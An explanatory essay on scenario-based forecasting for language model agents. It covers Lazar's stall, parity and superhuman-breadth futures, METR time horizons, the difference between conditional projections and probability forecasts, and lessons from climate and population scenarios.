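# Scenario-based forecasting of language model agents: stalling, parity with people at using computers, and superhuman breadth

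## Language model agents and three possible futures for them

A language model agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions to take through software and tools. A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can respond sensibly in writing to almost any request. A chatbot uses such a model to explain how to book a flight, whereas an agent uses one to make the booking.

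Nobody knows how far or how fast language model agents will improve, but governments and firms have to settle some questions about them before anyone finds out. One way to prepare is scenario-based forecasting, in which analysts describe several possible futures and work out what each would lead to, instead of relying on a single prediction. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) sketched three futures. Agents might stall for years, become as good as a competent person at using a computer, or surpass people in every dimension.

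### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot click on anything, and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations unless some other program feeds them back in. Everything else an agent needs comes from ordinary software around the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the process: it passes the model its instructions, turns the model's output into an action, and returns the result as new input. The scaffold supplies the things to act with, such as a web browser, a file store, a program for running code or a memory that lasts between sessions. (Many writers call all of it scaffolding.)

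The harness runs the model in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes what happened, and starts again. Reid and colleagues use this loop to decide whether a system is an agent. A fixed pipeline in which a model summarises each incoming email and another program files the summary is not an agent, because nothing in the pipeline can change course when a step goes wrong. Words like "plan" and "decide" describe outputs here, so an agent plans when it produces what would count as planning if a person had produced it. This usage doesn't imply understanding or intent.

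Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They consider a system more agentic if it pursues more complex goals, works in more complex environments, plans more independently and acts more directly. A chatbot that advises a human hacker is low on directness, while a system that carries out the break-in itself is high on all four. This graded definition is probably more useful for forecasting than a sharp line between agents and other systems, because the three scenarios differ almost entirely in how far along these scales agents get.

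### One task from start to finish

Suppose an employee comes back from a conference with four receipts somewhere in her mailbox and tells an agent to file the expense report. The harness gives the model that instruction, a list of the available tools and perhaps a stored note with her department's billing code. The model writes a short plan and a first action, a search of the mailbox for receipts from the days of the trip. The harness runs the search and returns the results. The model picks out four messages, requests their attachments and reads off the amounts, one of them from a photograph of a restaurant bill.

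Next the harness opens the expense site in a browser and sends the model a picture of the page. The model answers with an instruction to click a spot or type a figure into a field, and the harness carries it out and sends back a new picture. When the site rejects the hotel bill because the currency is missing, the error message appears in the next picture, and the model fills in the currency and tries again. Once all four items are in, the model compares the total on the page with the sum of the receipts. Before the final click, the harness may pause and ask the employee to approve. Such checkpoints are one of the main ways an organisation limits how much an agent can do alone.

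If the whole job takes thirty steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes the job with probability $p^{30}$. That is 74% when $p$ is 0.99 and 21% when $p$ is 0.95. Toner and colleagues made the same point without the numbers, using an example from their workshop in May 2024. They asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The formula is too pessimistic about mistakes the agent can see, like the missing currency, because the loop gives it a chance to fix them. It is more accurate for mistakes that produce no visible error. If the agent charges the dinner to the wrong project, the site accepts the form and the next picture shows nothing wrong.

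Agents have become much better at this kind of work since 2024. Reid and colleagues credit much of the gain to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The method is unusually well suited to software engineering, where tests expose errors quickly, but poorly suited to legal work, which only a qualified practitioner can judge. The expense report falls in between, because the site checks the currency but deciding whether the dinner was a proper business expense takes judgment.

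### Lazar's three futures

In an essay that the Carnegie Endowment published on 1 May 2025, Lazar defends working out the ethics of a technology before it arrives, using language model agents as the running example. Lazar describes three possible futures for these agents in only a few sentences and does not name the futures. Here they are called stall, computer-use parity and superhuman breadth.

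In a **stall**, agents remain too unreliable for years to do consequential work unsupervised. Lazar identifies the obstacle as the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what an agent can do in a good run and what it does dependably. For example, an agent might file an expense report perfectly in a demonstration but get enough reports wrong in the office that somebody has to check every one, which eliminates most of the saving.

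**Computer-use parity** means that agents are widely used and can do nearly everything on a computer that a competent human user can. In this future, agents easily handle the expense report and much of the other work of the person who used to process it.

**Superhuman breadth** is the future in which agents exceed the human baseline in every dimension. A system that outperforms all human programmers but handles a delicate negotiation worse than an ordinary manager does not meet this condition.

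Lazar notes that a case can be made for almost any distribution of probabilities over the three futures. He adds that something else could happen instead, so the three probabilities need not add up to 100%. Agents might, for instance, become far better than people at software and mathematics but stay mediocre at choosing what is worth doing. Besides how likely each future is, Lazar wants to know how it would affect society. He thinks this can be answered because all three lie within the "technological horizon", his term for the range of futures that people can understand from present technology and institutions.

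### Scenarios, baselines and time horizons

A scenario is a possible future described in enough detail that someone can work out its consequences. Lazar's three are not yet that detailed. For example, "nearly everything a competent user can do" does not specify which users, which programs or how many failures are tolerable.

A human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, removes some of that vagueness, but the choice of group matters a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task with no background on the project,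 as a new hire or a freelancer would, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. Matching these people is therefore harder in some ways than matching the average office worker, but easier in other ways than matching an experienced colleague.

METR uses these people's completion times to compute a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. For each agent it fits a curve to the record of successes and failures. With $t$ for the time a task takes a human expert, the curve has the form

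$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

where a larger $a$ means a more capable agent and a larger $b$ means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the curve passes through one half, or $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is that figure multiplied by $4^{-1/b}$, so it is always shorter.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. GPT-5's reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure covers mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring,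 so it provides little direct evidence of how well GPT-5 handles other office work, such as expense reports.

When Lazar wrote, the best agents were at about 110 minutes on the same measure, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to distinguish between strong models. METR's suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

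Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Even so, the growth since early 2025 is too large to be an artefact of the measure, which makes it hard to put most of the probability on a future in which capabilities stop improving soon. The growth is only weak evidence against a stall in reliability, because these horizons are measured at a 50% success rate.

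### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario-based forecasting predates AI agents by some seventy years. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, was trying to think through nuclear war between superpowers. There were no past cases to extrapolate from, so he wrote out how a crisis might begin and what each side could do next. He called these sequences scenarios, a word from the film industry, and meant them as aids to thought, not predictions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener applied the approach to society at large, with a "surprise-free" projection and variations on it.

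The oil company Shell made the method famous. Demand for oil had grown so steadily since the Second World War that Shell's planners could forecast it by extending the trend. Around 1970 two of them, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, began to doubt that this would keep working. Wack's team looked at the interests of the governments that owned the oil. Some would soon earn more from exports than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground just as the importing countries were coming to depend on it. The team presented Shell's directors with scenarios that included a supply crisis. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output, and within a few months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

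Wack later argued, in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Conditions usually change little, so a company learns to trust its forecasts, which then fail when conditions do change and the company most needs a warning. One well-known success, recounted largely by the people responsible for it, does not show that scenarios generally lead to better decisions. But Wack's criticism of forecasts applies reasonably well to agents. The time horizon has grown along a fairly smooth exponential, much as oil demand did, but that trend is little help in predicting what happens if training methods or funding reach a limit, or if AI begins to speed up its own development. Governments now use scenarios too, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published its own for AI.

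### Agents in late 2026

By late 2026 agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do less well where no program can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks of both kinds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator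 Ramez Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. He derived those estimates from another index instead of measuring them, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Businesses seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In the Australian consultations behind Reid and colleagues' report, companies mostly used agents for internal work that a person or a program could check, or kept them to narrow, closely guarded jobs for customer-facing work.

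Each future calls for different decisions. A firm that expects a stall should keep the people who can catch an agent's mistakes, and a legislature should concentrate on who pays when nobody catches them. If agents reach parity with people at using computers, the pressing choices are whether to expand unemployment insurance for people whose jobs consist of operating software, what to teach trainees, and how a bank or benefits office can tell a customer from the customer's agent. Superhuman breadth would raise the questions of who may run systems whose work no person can check, and whether anyone else could stop them. Several of these choices take years to carry out, and any of the three futures, or none of them, may have arrived by the time a training programme for clerks that begins this year produces its first graduates.

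## How a conditional projection differs from a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely an event is. A conditional projection is a claim about what would follow if a stated scenario came about, with no claim about how likely the scenario is. For example, someone planning a training programme for clerks might ask an analyst for a forecast of whether agents will match people at using computers before the first students graduate, and for a projection of what would happen to clerical jobs if they did. Answering Lazar's question of how each of his three futures would affect society requires projections.

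### What would show each to be wrong

A usable forecast names an event, a date and a number, such as a 30% chance that the United States will employ a fifth fewer clerks at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. The 2030 employment figures cannot refute this by themselves, because a 30% forecast allows for both outcomes. They could refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. What counts against a forecaster is her record: of all the events she put at 30%, about three in ten should have happened. (Formal scoring rules come up later, with the question of whether to give the scenarios probabilities at all.)

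A projection consists of a scenario, some background assumptions and a consequence. For example, an analyst might project that if agents reach computer-use parity by 2028 and employment law stays as it is, the United States will employ a fifth fewer clerks within three years. This is wrong if parity arrives, the law stays the same and the clerks keep their jobs. It is also unjustified, whatever happens later, if the analyst forgot that many clerks spend half the day on the phone.

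If agents stall instead, analysts cannot use the employment figures to test the projection. In elementary logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, which would make every projection about a scenario that never happens correct. Analysts mean something stronger, that the scenario would lead to the consequence, and they need evidence of how it would do so. They also need to write down their background assumptions beforehand. Some assumption nearly always fails, so an analyst who lists them only afterwards can blame any mistake on one that failed.

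Climate scientists can partly test a projection even when its scenario didn't quite happen. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 old projections of global temperature with later observations, and ten matched. Some of the others missed because the modellers had assumed the wrong emissions, so the team also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of heating by greenhouse gases and other influences. On that test 14 of the 17 matched. James Hansen's 1988 projection predicted too much warming mainly because he had assumed too much methane and too many CFCs, while his model's response to them was about right. Analysts should be able to test projections about agents in a similar way. They could take a projection from 2025, replace its assumed capabilities with the ones agents actually have in an industry such as software, and see whether the predicted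 effect on jobs appears.

### Three readings of "if agents reach parity, then X"

The sentence "if agents reach parity, electricity prices will rise sharply" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

It may be a conditional probability, which is about what to expect on learning that parity has arrived. With $S$ for parity and $X$ for the price rise,

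$$P(X \mid S) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } S)}{P(S)}$$

or the share of parity futures, weighted by probability, in which prices rise. Why the two go together doesn't matter.

A conditional projection may instead describe the effect of causing parity, by comparing a world in which somebody makes parity happen with an otherwise identical world in which nobody does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics for this, writes the probability of an outcome X when somebody brings about scenario S as $P(X \mid do(S))$.

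The probability of an outcome given that an event happens can differ widely from its probability if someone makes the event happen. Suppose there is an even chance that investors keep pouring money into AI. If they do, agents reach parity with probability 80%, and electricity prices rise with probability 60% because of the new data centres. If they don't, the figures are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that parity itself has no influence on prices. Investment stays heavy in 80% of the cases where agents reach parity, so the chance of a price rise given parity is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 50%. Given no parity, it is only 20%. But causing or preventing parity without affecting investment would leave the chance at 35%. A power company that has just learned that agents have reached parity should plan on the 50%. A legislator who bans capable agents to hold prices down would not affect prices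 unless the ban also scared off investors.

Finally, the sentence may be a loose way of claiming that some feature of agents raises the chance of X, other things being equal. Agents that work around the clock use electricity all night, which pushes prices up. Agents that are good at running factory equipment might cut waste, which pushes prices down. Both claims can be true, but neither gives the size of the effect, so together they leave open whether prices will rise or fall. Refuting the claim about night-time use would require evidence that working around the clock does not raise prices in the kind of economy the claim is about, and a fall in prices would not be enough to show that.

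### From projections to a forecast

Projections become a forecast once somebody adds weights. If a set of scenarios $S_1, S_2, \dots$ covers every possibility and no two can happen together, the law of total probability gives the overall chance of a harm $H$:

$$P(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)$$

Lazar's three futures leave out some possibilities, which a later section covers. For now, we can assume that the three are exhaustive and that two people agree on how likely some harm is in each.

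| Scenario | Chance of harm in that scenario | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 5% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Computer-use parity | 30% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Superhuman breadth | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of harm | | 18% | 42.5% |

The first person gets $0.03 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.18$ and the second gets $0.005 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.425$. They agree on every projection, but their forecasts differ by 24.5 percentage points. They disagree only about how far agents will get, so more research on the harm won't resolve the disagreement. They should look at evidence such as time horizons and failure rates.

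Two people can also reach the same forecast from different projections. Someone who shares the second person's weights, but puts the harm at 5%, 15% and 23% in the three scenarios, arrives at 18%, as the first person did. The two would give a minister the same forecast while disagreeing about nearly all the weights and projections behind it. If the minister then learned that agents had reached parity, one adviser would tell him 30% and the other 15%. Analysts should therefore publish their projections and weights along with their forecasts.

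The formula works only with conditional probabilities. A claim that some feature makes the harm more likely doesn't provide a number, and an estimate of an effect can provide the wrong one, as the electricity example showed. Projections that assume institutions stay as they are also need adjusting. Suppose the chance of harm at parity is 30% under present law, and there is an even chance that a legislature acts in time and cuts it to 10%. The formula should then use 20%, the average of the two.

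### Lazar's method

The philosopher Deborah Johnson wrote about "anticipatory ethics" for software agents in 2011, long before language models could act as agents. Lazar uses the term for identifying a technology's ethical problems early enough to change the technology. He thinks this is most worthwhile when progress is fast, a laboratory result could soon be in wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and somebody can still influence which of them occurs. He concedes that whether AI will soon be in wide use is contentious, because new technologies often spread slowly.

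Lazar's aims have become more modest since *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), which set out to describe "the most likely and consequential ways" these systems would change society over five to ten years. Identifying the most likely changes requires a forecast. The 2025 essay no longer tries to identify them, and proceeds roughly as follows.

The analyst begins by choosing a system within the technological horizon, meaning a plausible extension of systems that exist now. People understand such a system fairly well. They can also influence it, because the companies likely to build it already exist and are making design choices today. The only way to influence a purely hypothetical machine would be to stop AI research altogether. It is harder to judge whether superhuman agents fall within the horizon, and the discussion of that scenario returns to this question.

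The analyst then holds the surrounding society roughly fixed, including its laws, political alignments, economic incentives and customs. Lazar expects society to change, but an analyst who let everything vary at once would have to forecast all those changes before she could say anything about agents.

Next she looks for features of the system that are likely to affect that society. Lazar borrows the word "affordances" for properties that make an outcome more or less likely without guaranteeing it. Agents, for example, let whoever directs them carry out long sequences of tasks without supervision, and in the present economy a few large platform companies have considerable power over their users.

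Lazar derives particular hazards and opportunities from such pairs. From one pair, he concludes that agents will tend to concentrate power further in the platform companies. He presents this as one of several tendencies, and says competition law or a different design might offset it. He doesn't judge whether agents will be good or bad for society overall. The list is meant for people who can act on it, such as a developer deciding whether users may move their agent's memory to a competitor.

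This restraint responds to some embarrassing predictions. Lazar recalls that writers expected personalised feeds to trap everyone in a filter bubble, and later expected AI-generated text to wreck democratic institutions. Both times, they predicted how society would change from what the technology could do, without accounting for how people and institutions would react. Looking for features and hazards makes that mistake less tempting.

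It also makes the work harder to check. Lazar's main example of success is the warnings about discrimination by machine learning. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems in decisions about people would disadvantage minorities, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that research might have feared. Lazar credits the warnings, which is plausible because companies did withdraw or repair several systems after researchers exposed them. But the harm would also have been small if the warnings had been exaggerated from the start. Lazar doesn't compare places that acted on the warnings with places that ignored them, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

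### The method applied to democracy

In September 2025 Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, published a paper on what language model agents could do to democracy. Their condition is that agents perform a wide range of tasks at a level between that of a competent person and an expert. These agents have substantial "task-autonomy", so they can finish a piece of work without supervision, but limited "role-autonomy", so they cannot take over a whole job and people still have to decide what needs doing. The expense-report agent fits this description if it files any report it receives but never decides that the company's travel policy needs changing. Lazar and Cuéllar also leave out agents that greatly speed up science.

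Before turning to the agents, they describe four problems in the society the agents will enter: economic inequality and stagnation, a damaged public sphere, the power of large companies, and elected leaders who use the law to dismantle checks on themselves. Then they ask how agents with these features would affect each problem.

Lazar and Cuéllar's economic argument depends on agents doing office work more cheaply than people. They point to the American manufacturing towns that lost work to China after 2001, where overall employment took more than a decade to recover and resentment helped populist politicians. They also cite research in which inequality predicts democratic decline. They infer that agents could weaken democracy by displacing office workers, even if agents make the economy as a whole richer.

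In their argument about company power, Lazar and Cuéllar note that Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. They suggest that agents able to do many American jobs could easily double or triple that revenue. If all the extra money came from American wages, doubling would take about a sixth of those wages and tripling about a third. For revenue to grow that much, the companies would also have to keep prices high. But elsewhere in the paper, they note that many firms can build strong models and that the cost of running them is falling quickly, which suggests that much of the gain would go to customers instead. The projection therefore needs an assumption about competition as well as one about capabilities, so a reader could accept the stated condition and reasonably reject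 the conclusion.

The discussion of government is more convincing, partly because it is more limited. At present a president's orders pass through officials who can object, delay or refuse. Agents that carry out instructions reliably would remove that check, which is a hazard, but they could also help an elected government deliver what it promised and catch officials who favour their friends. Which effect is larger depends on safeguards that legislators haven't written yet, and Lazar and Cuéllar don't predict it. They treat agents' ability to negotiate and search on a person's behalf in much the same way. It could help companies watch their users, or give each citizen an agent that shields her from surveillance and argues her case.

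Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish their approach from three others. Forecasters assign probabilities to particular social outcomes, for instance through prediction markets. Writers for a general audience often try to combine all the effects into a net judgment. Writers of narrative scenarios tell a coherent story along what they presume to be the median path. Lazar and Cuéllar call their approach humbler because they look at selected features and claim only that these raise or lower the chance of certain harms and benefits. They do not call it better, and they acknowledge that a reader might see the humility as a vice.

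A narrative can show how effects interact, which a list of separate hazards easily misses. For example, the loss of office jobs would cut income tax revenue just when more people needed benefits. But every added step makes the whole story less likely, even when it makes the story more believable. The probabilities multiply, as they did for the steps of the expense report, so a story with ten steps at 80% each has about an 11% chance of happening. A detailed narrative is therefore useful for finding interactions but is a poor guide to what will probably happen, even if every step in it is the most likely one.

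### Projections of climate and population

Other fields have used projections for decades, and demography is the simplest case. To project a country's population, demographers start with the number of men and women of each age, apply assumed death rates as each group gets older, add the births implied by an assumed fertility rate, and add or subtract migrants. Once they have fixed those assumptions, the rest is arithmetic. The United Nations also publishes a variant in which each country's fertility stays at its present level indefinitely. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but the variant shows how much future population depends on changes in fertility.

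The UN also publishes probability forecasts of population. In its 2022 edition, the low variant assumed that women in every country would have, on average, half a child fewer than in the main projection, and gave about 7 billion people in 2100. The high variant assumed half a child more and gave almost 15 billion. The UN's probability forecast, made with a statistical model of past changes in fertility and mortality, gave a 95% probability that the population would be between 8.9 and 12.4 billion. That range is much narrower because surprises in different countries partly cancel out, whereas each variant shifts fertility in the same direction in every country for the rest of the century. Reading the two variants as the bounds of a forecast would therefore greatly overstate the UN's uncertainty.

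In climate science, a scenario specifies emissions and land use, and climate models calculate the resulting warming. *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, follows the definition of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Under that definition, a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". An IPCC workshop report (2023) describes the scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) reserves "prediction" for the short-term development of a weather system from a known starting state, with a probability that people can later verify.

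Climate scientists also use scenarios to estimate what policies would achieve. They compare a baseline scenario without further climate policy, which the IPCC (2014) calls a "counterfactual construction", with scenarios in which governments cut emissions. An analyst could do the same for agents by projecting the parity scenario with and without, say, a law that makes companies liable for their agents' mistakes.

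In 2011, scientists published RCP8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions and no climate policy. According to *Factcheck*, an article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the IPCC's 2013 report projected warming of about 4.3°C by the end of the century under this scenario, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. The range covers uncertainty about how the climate would respond to those emissions, but not about whether the emissions will occur. The IPCC's next report gave a best estimate of 4.4°C for the scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, so the projection barely changed over a decade in which the scenario itself became much less believable.

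Climate modellers hold part of the world fixed, just as Lazar does. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set of emissions scenarios, in all of which the economy develops as if climate change did no damage. This lets other researchers use the scenarios to calculate the damage separately. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that the assumption matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. Lazar's assumption that institutions stay fixed probably has the same weakness, since it is a reasonable approximation if agents stall but a poor one if they surpass people at everything.

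Projections about agents also have a weaker basis than projections about population or climate. Demographers can rely on arithmetic and climate scientists on well-tested physics, but no comparable theory connects agents' abilities to wages or elections. Lazar and Cuéllar have to rely on historical analogies and on correlations between inequality and democratic decline, so their conclusions can be quite uncertain even if one accepts every assumption about the agents.

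### Readers take projections for predictions

One objection to conditional projections is that readers use them as forecasts, as the demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed of demographers' projections in the 1970s. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology drop the condition themselves. He said they begin a sentence with an "if" about a merely possible device and end it by demanding attention for the consequences, as though the device were on its way.

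The history of RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, shows how a conditional projection can be mistaken for a forecast. Its creators stressed that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of their scenarios, as Carbon Brief wrote in 2019 in a passage quoted in Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Some researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggested that the world was heading there. Emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s, but then their growth flattened, and for the past decade they have been closer to a medium scenario, RCP4.5. When Van Vuuren and colleagues left such high emissions out of their new set of scenarios in April 2026, President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues replied that scenarios are not predictions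 and that the IPCC had neither developed RCP8.5 nor made any such admission. Detlef van Vuuren told The New Republic that the scenarios "are not prediction machines", and the IPCC issued its own correction.

Even specialists sometimes mislabel scenarios as forecasts. In September 2026 Hausfather, who co-wrote the Carbon Brief article, also co-wrote a *New York Times* opinion piece that called the new scenarios "forecasts". Pielke (2026) objected to the word in *Fool Us Once*. Roger Pielke Jr. has long criticized how climate researchers use extreme scenarios, but he was right on this point.

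Lazar answers that projections which only assume some level of capability cannot plausibly add to the hype about AI. He is right about what such projections assert, but probably not about what readers take away from them. His paper with Cuéllar is careful about its conditions, yet it opens with the forecast that "our democracies will soon be infused with AI agents".

A better reply is that people misread probability forecasts too, for example by taking a 30% chance to mean that something won't happen. And if analysts published no projections, officials would still make assumptions about what agents will do, with less to base them on. The RCP8.5 story does show that a disclaimer in the original paper isn't enough. Authors can also repeat the condition wherever they state the result, put several scenarios side by side, and avoid names such as "business as usual" or "baseline" that sound like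 predictions. On its climate data site, the World Bank says that a projection becomes a prediction when somebody brands it "most likely". By that rule, an author who calls parity the most likely future has made a forecast and should defend it as one.

### Choosing scenarios takes some view of probability

The other objection is that analysts who decline to give probabilities still use them when they choose scenarios. Lazar picked three of the many possible futures for agents. He left out one in which every developer abandons language models next year, presumably because he thought it very unlikely.

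Climate scientists openly judge how likely their scenarios are without assigning them probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be "plausible", which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they admit that this is a subjective judgment. They excluded emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. They also expect people to find their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between. But they give no probabilities because the methods for producing them require choices on which researchers disagree. Pielke, in *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, noticed that the IPCC's previous assessment also assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios but described the most extreme ones as unlikely.

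The objection is correct, but judging a scenario likely enough to study requires only a threshold, whereas a forecast requires a probability for every scenario. Scenarios can also be chosen for reasons other than likelihood. A future with a 1% chance may deserve study if it would be disastrous and cheap to prevent, and the UN's constant-fertility variant is informative although almost nobody expects it to come true. The objection still rules out presenting a set of scenarios as if no judgment of likelihood had gone into it.

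Whether people with different forecasts agree on which scenarios to study depends on the threshold they use. If the two people who put the overall chance of harm at 18% and 42.5% both agreed to study any scenario with at least a 5% chance, they would study the same three. With a threshold of 20%, the first would drop superhuman breadth and the second would drop stall, so parity would be the only scenario they would both project.

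## Defining the scenarios so that they can be told apart

A scenario's definition is sharp enough when observers with the same evidence agree on whether the scenario has happened. One person might take computer-use parity to mean that an agent passes a laboratory test of office work, while another takes it to mean that most offices use such agents. If an agent passes the test but few offices use it, the two will disagree about whether parity has arrived, and nobody can score a forecast of it.

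The debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, shows what happens without such a definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compared nine ways of defining it. By one, the language models of mid-2023 were already AGI. By OpenAI's, a system has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A stricter version in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on even the year in which AGI arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

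### How the loose descriptions overlap

Lazar offered his three futures as sketches, and they overlap. Agents could reach parity in 2028 and then stop improving until 2035, which would fit both stall and parity. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper with four scenarios of its own, similarly notes that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then reach a plateau. Superhuman breadth also includes parity, since an agent that exceeds people in every dimension can use a computer at least as well as they can. If someone gives parity 40% and superhuman breadth 15%, the 40% may therefore already include the 15%, leaving 25% for parity without superhuman breadth.

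"Stall" has two senses as well. Lazar uses it to mean that agents stay unreliable. In the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues call Progress Stalls, capabilities stop growing soon after 2025. As a rough indication, they expected agents in that scenario to complete software tasks of about four hours, at a 50% success rate, in mid-2030. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that mark by March 2026, even at the low end of METR's estimate. So the stall they describe has not happened in software, though agents could still stay unreliable.

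### Performance, generality and autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe AI systems along two main dimensions. One is performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's written English only with that of fluent, literate people. An Emerging system is at about the level of an unskilled person. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody.

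Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Those are the only two ratings for generality, narrow and general, although the share of tasks would be a finer measure. A system is general if it reaches the level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, probably below 100%, but decline to set a figure. Two observers could therefore easily disagree about whether a system that reaches the level on 85% of tasks is general.

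Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the ability to act without outside direction or control. They found no standard measure of it and proposed a graded scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The distinction that matters for the three scenarios is between task-autonomy and role-autonomy, which also covers deciding what needs doing. Agents in a stall lack task-autonomy in most work that matters. Parity requires task-autonomy but not role-autonomy, because a competent computer user may only do what a manager asks. Superhuman breadth requires both, because choosing the right task is a skill people can have. These criteria concern what agents can do alone, and Morris and colleagues stress that people may still decide to allow them less.

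### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD has tried to measure AI against the whole range of human abilities. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts drew up nine scales, each running from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for AI that covers every aspect of the human ability. The table gives the ratings for late 2024 and the scores that Hobbs and colleagues assign to three of their scenarios for 2030. In their fourth scenario, Progress Stalls, the ratings stay at their late 2024 levels.

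| Indicator | What it covers | Late 2024 | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
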